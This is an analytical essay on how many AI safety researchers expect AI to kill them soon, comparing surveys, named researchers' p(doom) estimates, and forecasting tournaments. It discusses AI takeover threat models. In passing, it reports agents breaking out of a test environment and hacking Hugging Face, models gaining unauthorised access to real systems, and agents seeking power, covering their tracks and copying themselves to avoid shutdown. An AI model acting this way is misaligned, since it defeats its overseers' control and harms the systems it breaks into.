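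Since the upper end of the middle half is 50%, roughly a quarter of the respondents, or about 15 people, answered 50% or higher. Some of them probably said exactly 50%, which is a popular answer, so between nine and about 15 thought the outcome more likely than not. Any respondent who expects AI to wipe out humanity within ten years must be among them.

But most of them may not have expected to die soon. The question did not mention AI. One respondent thought complete extinction was fairly hard to cause and most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed.

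Counting disempowerment alongside extinction makes a bigger difference. Another respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not even make the future bad. For that person, the survey's headline figure is mostly about humans losing control. One respondent wouldn't call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if today's humans were no longer around. Another thought that if humanity cedes control, extinction is quite likely as well. The organisers did not ask for separate numbers for extinction and disempowerment, so nobody can say how much of the 25% refers to people dying.

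The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and asked respondents for the year by which it had a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2033, and 73% of respondents named 2035 or earlier. Several said that including manual jobs had pushed their dates back, in one case by one to three years. Most of the group therefore expected the dangerous period to start within a decade, so the later decades before 2100 don't necessarily account for most of the risk they had in mind.

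Take a respondent who answered 70% and saw a 65% chance of AGI by early 2036. If the whole 70% came from AI and every catastrophe killed everyone soon after AGI arrived, this person's chance of dying from AI within ten years would be

0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, or about 46%.

That is a frightening probability, but it is still below half. A respondent with the same view of timing would have to answer above 77% for the result to exceed half. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and only 22% of respondents gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. These assumptions favor the pessimistic reading, since they treat disempowerment as death. Probably only a few of the 59 expected to die from AI within years, though the published figures don't rule out as many as 15.

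The attendees' priorities also suggest that many of them were thinking about other kinds of disaster. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). Only 15% included technical safety research when choosing up to three areas most in need of significantly more resources. A group that mostly expected misaligned AI to kill them in the next decade would be unlikely to answer like this. However, people can greatly fear misaligned AI and still think that work on it already gets enough resources, and those who expected AGI by 2032 did lean towards more of that work.

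A few individuals have given the dated estimates that the surveys lack. In the comments on the Summit results, Buck Shlegeris of the safety organisation Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the same period but is for extinction alone. He leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Both men are very worried, but neither estimate means that he expects to die early.

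### Who is in the sample

People who think the risk from AI is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. A commenter on the Summit results who writes as "titotal" pointed out that this must make the average risk estimate higher than it would be among experts in general. It also affects forecasts of timing, to a lesser extent, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to work on the problem now. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

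This selection effect seriously weakens the 25% as evidence of how dangerous AI is. It matters much less for finding out what safety researchers believe, because people who never joined the field are not safety researchers. For that purpose, the respondents need to resemble the rest of the field, and the Summit survey drew sharper criticism on this point.

A commenter named Jan objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain cluster of ideas, given them memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, and then presented their survey answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Ollie Rodriguez replied for the organisers that the description of the group was fair for an event about existential risk, but that Jan overestimated the influence of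 the memos. He said that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading any. His impression was that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought Rodriguez had missed Jan's point. He listed five groups outside the Summit's core that care about existential risk: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned with whether the meeting included the most influential critics within each group, such as Yudkowsky, and expected it to do a "not great, not terrible" job of this. He also doubted that it made sense to average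 the answers of so many people and call them all leaders, since he considered only a few in each group to be leading thinkers.

This criticism is convincing, but it doesn't show that the 25% is too high. Staff at MIRI and campaigners for a pause tend to be more pessimistic than the rest of the field, so including more of them would raise the median and add to the answers near 90%. Including more academics would probably lower the median. The net effect could go either way, and Bensinger's table suggests that it could be large, since a survey's result depends heavily on how many people from one small institute take part.

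Other surveys of the field have had to make similar choices. In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the organisers said they had looked for people who spend more than five hours a week on one of effective altruism's causes, and they thought this was largely why their results differed from those of a broader survey of the movement. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) instead used 17 interviews to find out what safety experts agree and disagree on. The interviewer chose this method because many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI laboratories and shared offices. Interviews can bring out views that a questionnaire might not anticipate, but 17 are too few to estimate how common a view is.

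A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 shows how much a self-selected group can differ from everyone else. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

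Before Soares spoke, the median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was about 50%. That is higher than among the Summit attendees, although only ten of the 89 described themselves as experts on the subject. About half worked outside academia, and another 13 were retired. The difference is probably mostly because people who choose to attend a talk on why everyone will die are already inclined to believe it. Kestin and Soares had also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which AI Impacts had not done and which probably raised the answers.

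The gap was also large on a question without such a condition. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. Views may have changed in the two years between the surveys, and only four of the 89 people at the lecture were undergraduates. But a gap of about 53 points on identical wording is a reason to be wary of polls taken at events about AI risk.

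After the lecture, the median was in the 60–80% range and the mean had risen six points to 57%. The shift depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the average rose 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rose three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered theirs, though ten people are too few to establish a trend. Some of the audience may have given higher answers because they felt they were expected to.

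These results are somewhat relevant to Jan's complaint about the memos. If an hour with one of the field's most forceful pessimists barely changed the views of people who already knew the arguments, the memos probably didn't change the Summit attendees' probabilities much either. They could more easily have changed the attendees' answers about priorities, because several of the most popular memos called for the shift that 43 of the 59 later supported.

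## What named researchers have said in public

Most survey respondents are anonymous, so nobody can ask them what they meant. With a named researcher, readers can check the exact wording, what the person counted as doom, and whether they later changed their mind. But researchers who publish an estimate are not a random sample of the field. Those who put the chance of doom at 90% have more reason to speak up than those who put it at 3%, and reporters have more reason to quote them.

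### The lists of 2023

Lists of p(doom) figures began to circulate online in early 2023. One of the best known came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many AI safety researchers read. He published it in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) on 13 March, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The lowest figures were 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill, and the highest was more than 90% for Yudkowsky. Christiano was at 10–20%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35% and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy at 50%.

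The people on Alexander's list had answered different questions, though he presented their answers as different views of the risk of human extinction. He noted that Karnofsky's 50% was for "a somewhat related question". The 5–10% for the median machine-learning researcher comes from Grace's survey and covers disempowerment as well as extinction. The figure of about 30% for the average person working on alignment matches Bensinger's 2021 results and, if Alexander took it from there, covers far more than everyone dying.

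None of the entries includes a time horizon. Alexander put his own estimate at around 33% and wrote that it was "very plausible that we die", but he pictured AI as capable as a human genius arriving in the 2030s and AI capable of killing everyone in the 2040s. His 33% was therefore not an estimate of the chance of dying within ten years.

He also warned that the list wrongly made everyone except Yudkowsky look as if they were at 50% or below. He wrote that he had trouble thinking of other pessimists who were famous enough and had given a specific number.

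### Three numbers from one person

Christiano's estimates depend heavily on which event he is estimating. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and led alignment work at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. In April 2023 he told the *Bankless* podcast there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. He also gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. He published a breakdown after seeing people misinterpret numbers he had given on a podcast.

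| Outcome | Probability | What makes up the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

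The "50-50 chance of doom" refers to Christiano's 46% estimate. That combines a 20% chance that most people die with a 26% chance of doom in which most people survive at least the first ten years. He thought a takeover was as likely as not to leave most people alive, because he found it plausible that AI systems would care about humans a little. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so the 20% includes outcomes short of extinction.

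The ten years in the table start when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He did not say when that would be, so the breakdown doesn't give his estimate of the chance of dying by 2033. It does take into account that people will try to prevent a catastrophe. In the discussion below the post, he said that without such efforts he would raise the 15% for human-built systems to about 50%, which measures something different from his other 50% figure.

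Fortune covered the podcast on 3 May. The headline of Bove (2023), *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, used the better number, the one about people dying. But Bove also quoted the 50-50 figure without explaining that it included futures in which people survive, and wrote that the calamity might come "in the near future". Other newspapers led with the 50%, and "50% doom" is what many people remember. The reporters were not entirely to blame, since Christiano had used the word "doom" himself.

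### Ten public estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares collected statements by well-known scientists in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to their book. Everyone they quote signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, so the collection leaves out sceptics such as LeCun. It quotes Hinton as saying in 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk by Yudkowsky's institute, cites this alongside the much lower figure Hinton would give if he were advising governments, a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years.

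The table adds LeCun and several others. The second column shows who works on AI safety.

| Person | AI safety researcher? | Estimate | Event | Horizon | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | Yes | 99.99% | "p(doom)" | None given | By September 2026 | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes | Above 90%, as Alexander understood him | Extinction | None given | March 2023 | *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* |
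| Dan Hendrycks | Yes | Above 80%; about 20% two years earlier | "p(doom)" | None given | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Yes | 70% | "AI doom" | None given | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Above 50%; later 10–20% | "The existential threat" | None given | April 2024; August 2026 | Bensinger and colleagues; Scribner |
| Paul Christiano | Yes | 20%; newer figures for other events below | Most humans die | Ten years from powerful AI | April 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
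| Victoria Krakovna | Yes | About 20% | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Yoshua Bengio | Since 2023 | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given | 2023 | *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* |
| Dario Amodei | Formerly; now runs Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given | By September 2026 | Scribner |
| Yann LeCun | No | No number, but "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "p(doom)" | None given | By September 2026 | Scribner |

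Eight of the ten gave no time frame, and Christiano's begins at an unknown date. Only Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, answered a question close to whether safety researchers expect AI to kill them. An interviewer asked for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". She said about 20%, off the top of her head, after remarking that 2100 was very far away given how fast the technology was developing. So in 2023 she was seriously worried but thought AI would probably not kill her.

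The four highest estimates all come from safety researchers, though Christiano and Krakovna, who also work on safety, gave the same 20% as Bengio. Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in 2023 only that his number was probably between 10% and 90%, a range compatible with both the small-chance claim and near-certain doom.

At least two people in the table have given very different numbers at different times. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. He gave no date for the catastrophe, but has since expressed doubt that people will still be around when he reaches retirement age. Hinton's figure seems to have fallen from over 50% in 2024 to 10–20% in 2026, but he sometimes gives two figures at once, so the drop may only reflect which one he mentioned.

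People often describe Yudkowsky as even more certain than he is. Hinton once put Yudkowsky's confidence at 99.999%, but *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* corrects Hinton and calls that level of confidence insane. Yampolskiy's own figure, 99.99%, is almost as high.

Yudkowsky has been more willing to talk about dates since his TIME article. In February 2024 he told The Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten. No one in the field has said much more clearly that they expect to die within years. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, Yudkowsky and colleagues were more guarded. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people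 at everything, with anything like current methods. On 16 September 2026, the anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien gave away 1,000 copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026).

### The warnings of September 2026

By then, such warnings were front-page news again. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

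Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he was not a safety researcher. According to Fortune, he warned that some people working on AI believe it *could* threaten human life by the end of the decade. That warning is about what his colleagues consider possible, and it includes no probability. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, which is reasoning Yudkowsky had described in 2023.

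Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger's estimate is unusually useful because it specifies both the event and the time frame. "More than 10%" most naturally means somewhat above 10%. Strictly, it could also mean 60%, but someone who thought extinction more likely than not would hardly put it that way.

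A day after Coxon's announcement, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote, he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and wrote that if this happened "most people could die".

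Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported the next day that leading figures, including Hinton and Christiano, had backed Coxon. The headline goes further than Christiano did. His statement does not mention Coxon, and his percentages are for loss of control, not death. In 2023, he estimated that most humans would die in half of AI takeovers. If he still believes that, his 15% would imply a chance of about 7% or 8% that AI takes over and kills most people by late 2029.

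Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind explained their fears. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes several of them. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind research scientist who studies the inner workings of AI models, gave at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Unlike Hubinger, he gave no timeframe. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was anybody's guess whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or "maybe all dead".

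Nanda's remark is a good example of the small-chance claim. The Palisade project was for people who wanted to share their worries with the public, so it is not evidence of how common such worries are at the two companies.

### Christiano's lectures in November

Christiano went further in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Hinton hosts. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless*, by the Canadian journalist Paul Wells (2026), Christiano defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth. Ordinary people, and even the US president, would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military.

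He was mainly warning about loss of control, but he also talked about death. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans could no longer keep their environment habitable. He told the audience that for most of them, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

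Christiano's last remark could be true even if most of the audience won't die from AI, because the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada and accounts for only about a quarter of deaths. To overtake it, AI would need to have perhaps a 30% chance of killing a given person at some point in the rest of their life. Christiano may still believe that the probability is much higher.

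Christiano's most dramatic figure was that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly as they could. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, reports that this figure covered three years and that Christiano did not expect companies to go quite that fast. Dellinger also quotes two other people who work on AI risk. Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Buck Shlegeris saw maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would prevent people from going about life normally, "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of related disasters such as wars or released bioweapons.

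Shlegeris's estimate is remarkably high for such a short period, but it is well below 50% and includes disruptions that many people would survive.

Four days later, Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, attributed Shlegeris's quote to Christiano, even though the article cites Dellinger's. Wilkins also wrote that a coin toss might be the best odds available over the next year or so, but Christiano had given those odds as the result of the fastest possible development. The subtitle of Wells' article attributes to Christiano the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". He said that a takeover was a high risk and that many deaths were reasonably likely if it happened, and the combined probability may well be less than half. His 2023 numbers were misreported in the same way.

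On 16 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano how large the risk of a takeover was within 6 to 12 months (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano answered that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

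He was only choosing between two orders of magnitude, and his 4% from September was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. Several outlets nonetheless treated his answer as an estimate of 10%, which would be more than double the September figure. He had clearly become more worried over those two months, but the numbers don't show by how much.

### What changed after 2023

Christiano told an audience in Toronto that people who followed the field closely had found the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". Others give roughly the same reasons as he does.

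AI systems have begun to do much of the work of AI research. In his September statement, Christiano cited an OpenAI forecast that AI might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months. His own guess ranged from several months to several years. After that, better AI could produce still better AI, and he thought algorithms might improve more in six months than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By November he had pointed to further evidence that capabilities were rising quickly, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

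In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic soon disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Yudkowsky and colleagues trace the trouble to May, when agents first got loose inside OpenAI. Christiano drew a more general lesson about companies training agents to earn as much reward as they can. Theorists had long suspected that such training might lead agents to seek power and cover their tracks, and he thought the incidents showed that this was no longer just theory.

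He also thinks the companies would find it hard to stop. He told Patel their security is so weak that if they paused for safety reasons, somebody could steal their models or methods and race ahead.

The basic argument is old. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observed that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. His numbers fit this. In November he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and on the same assumption a takeover risk of more than 10%. If only superintelligence could take over that soon, the chance of a takeover given superintelligence is at least

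0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.3, or about 30%.

In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22% overall, and at about 50% or more if nobody tried to prevent it. The new figure falls between the two. These are rough numbers for slightly different events, but they suggest that he has not become much more pessimistic about what happens once superintelligence exists. He mainly expects it sooner. A researcher who makes that change can come to think that AI may kill them within their own lifetime, rather than kill a later generation, without changing their p(doom).

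### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Hubinger's estimate annoyed many people in the technology industry. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that when the head of alignment science at a leading company says 10%, most people assume it is an expert estimate. Yet no field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold also pointed readers to Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who considers it irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

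Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of data, but a p(doom) rests only on the speaker's reputation. Shendruk thinks that averaging many guesses produces another guess. The article also quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches about AI extinction more credible than anyone else's.

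Hinton calls all such estimates wild guesses, including his own. Christiano agrees that his figures don't come from a model. He wrote in 2023 that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. In the footnote to his September statement, he defends giving numbers as a way to state his subjective beliefs and communicate roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

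That reply is reasonable, because people who avoid vague numbers usually use even vaguer words. When Christiano spoke of a "high risk" in Toronto, listeners could take it to mean 15% or 60%. People who reject the numbers also tend to make estimates anyway. LeCun, for example, calls any p(doom) a wild guess but says that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The critics are right that a 10% estimate from Hubinger is poor evidence that the danger is 10%. It is much better evidence of what Hubinger believes, which is what matters for counting how many researchers expect to die. The guesswork still makes that count somewhat less reliable, because a person whose estimate varies between 33% and 66% may think catastrophe more likely than not on one day and less likely on another.

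Some critics doubt that the speakers are sincere. Dellinger points out that several work for nonprofits that need donations, and Fortune mentions the suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and so did participants in the Palisade project. Denials prove little, but the marketing theory fits some of these statements badly, because a company trying to impress its customers would not have its head of alignment science announce that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

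Yudkowsky and Soares dislike p(doom) for a different reason. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* they argue that a single number hides whether the speaker thinks the world *can't* prevent a catastrophe or merely *won't*. If most pessimists mean "won't" but everyone hears "can't", people may stop trying to prevent a disaster that is avoidable. They would prefer several probabilities, one for each way society might respond. Although they think the chance of AI killing everyone is far higher than 5%, they argue that even 5% would justify shutting down the field, and they complain that people in Silicon Valley forget this and trade the numbers like baseball cards.

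Critics of the numbers can misreport them too. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes the estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030", perhaps confusing the next decade with the current one. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 3% or 4% by 2030, so the error makes Hubinger's warning sound about three times as urgent as it was.

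## Forecasting tournaments and structured expert panels

Most of the estimates described so far took people a few minutes to produce. Forecasting tournaments and structured expert panels are designed to produce more considered estimates. Participants give an estimate, write down their reasons, read the reasons of people who disagree, and then estimate again, sometimes with money at stake. If people's estimates differ mainly because they haven't heard the other side, discussion should bring the estimates closer together.

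### Months of argument, few changed minds

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then discussed their forecasts with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.

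The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. They could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. This gives participants a reason to understand people who disagree with them, but nobody knows whether those who are good at predicting other people's answers are also good at predicting the distant future.

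Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the following medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
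| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The forecasts for 2030 come closer than any survey described so far to measuring whether people expect AI to kill them soon. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within about eight years at 1 in 5,000, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 in a million. A few experts may have expected to die, but they would have been far from typical. However, the tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and many participants have probably changed their minds about AI since.

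Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the AI figures with the tournament's headline figures for extinction from all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The median expert put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The 6% comes from experts in all the fields, most of whom do not specialise in AI, and is twice the AI experts' estimate of the risk from AI.

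The AI experts' 3% for extinction is hard to compare with the 10% median that Carlier and colleagues found among safety researchers in 2021, because that survey covered every kind of existential catastrophe. The tournament's experts thought a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction. They were also a more mixed group than the safety researchers, although 42% of the experts in all fields had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

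Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and they did not converge. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so the disagreement may have reflected their general outlook as much as their views on AI.

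The debate may also have been less thorough than the design suggests. One commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial pandemic forecast, and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls, and doubted that written comments could settle such complicated questions.

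Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Hadshar is rightly cautious about this result. Five people is a very small sample, and the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who were a fairly small social group and had often discussed forecasts with one another.

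Even the superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, made a version of the small-chance claim, because they did not treat the danger as negligible. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 additional researchers among efforts to prevent existential catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI in the final survey only when they imagined having $50 billion to distribute in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

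### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller and more intensive debate for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and published the results in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the worried side had eleven domain experts whom the institute found through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community.

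The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31 hours. Both groups read background material, talked by video and in writing, and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. All estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, that meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

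| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimate. But many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds. Three of the six worried people who became less worried cited the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

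The institute recruited these people because they were worried, and their definition of catastrophe excluded futures in which humanity loses control but lives comfortably. Their median of 20% is therefore a serious estimate of the chance of death or ruin, but it is well below half and covers 77 years.

The main task was to find *cruxes*, events that would change people's estimates when the outcome became known, usually by 2030. The institute gives an example of a useful crux for somebody who starts at 25%. This person thinks that the event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, has to equal the estimate the person started with:

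0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

So even a good crux would usually move this person by less than five points. One of the best cruxes the groups found was whether an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that AI could copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, who were 22.7 points apart, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

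The 5% figure is the share of the disagreement explained by one question. Several questions about the coming decade could together account for more, although the institute did not know how much their effects would overlap. It still concluded that the events it examined up to 2030 left most of the disagreement unexplained.

The longer run seems to matter more, though the institute gives no percentage for it. Both groups were almost equally confident that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

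The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The worried group gave a median of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, for a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The worried group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. Such a sceptic can take the danger seriously and still have no reason to fear for their own life. One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying the same way they would to a 25% chance.

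The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems, so the sceptics' 0.12% estimate may well be out of date. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests people take cues from those whose judgement they trust.

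### Five per cent or 1 in 15 million

The tournament also produced the strongest evidence that estimates of extinction risk depend on how people are asked to express them. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the forecasters. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

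In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the researchers first showed people examples of how likely various things are. There is a 1 in 2 chance that a tossed coin will land on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning will kill a given person, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. The respondents then had to fill in X in "1 in X". Their median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first of these is lower than the original answer by a factor of

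0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000.

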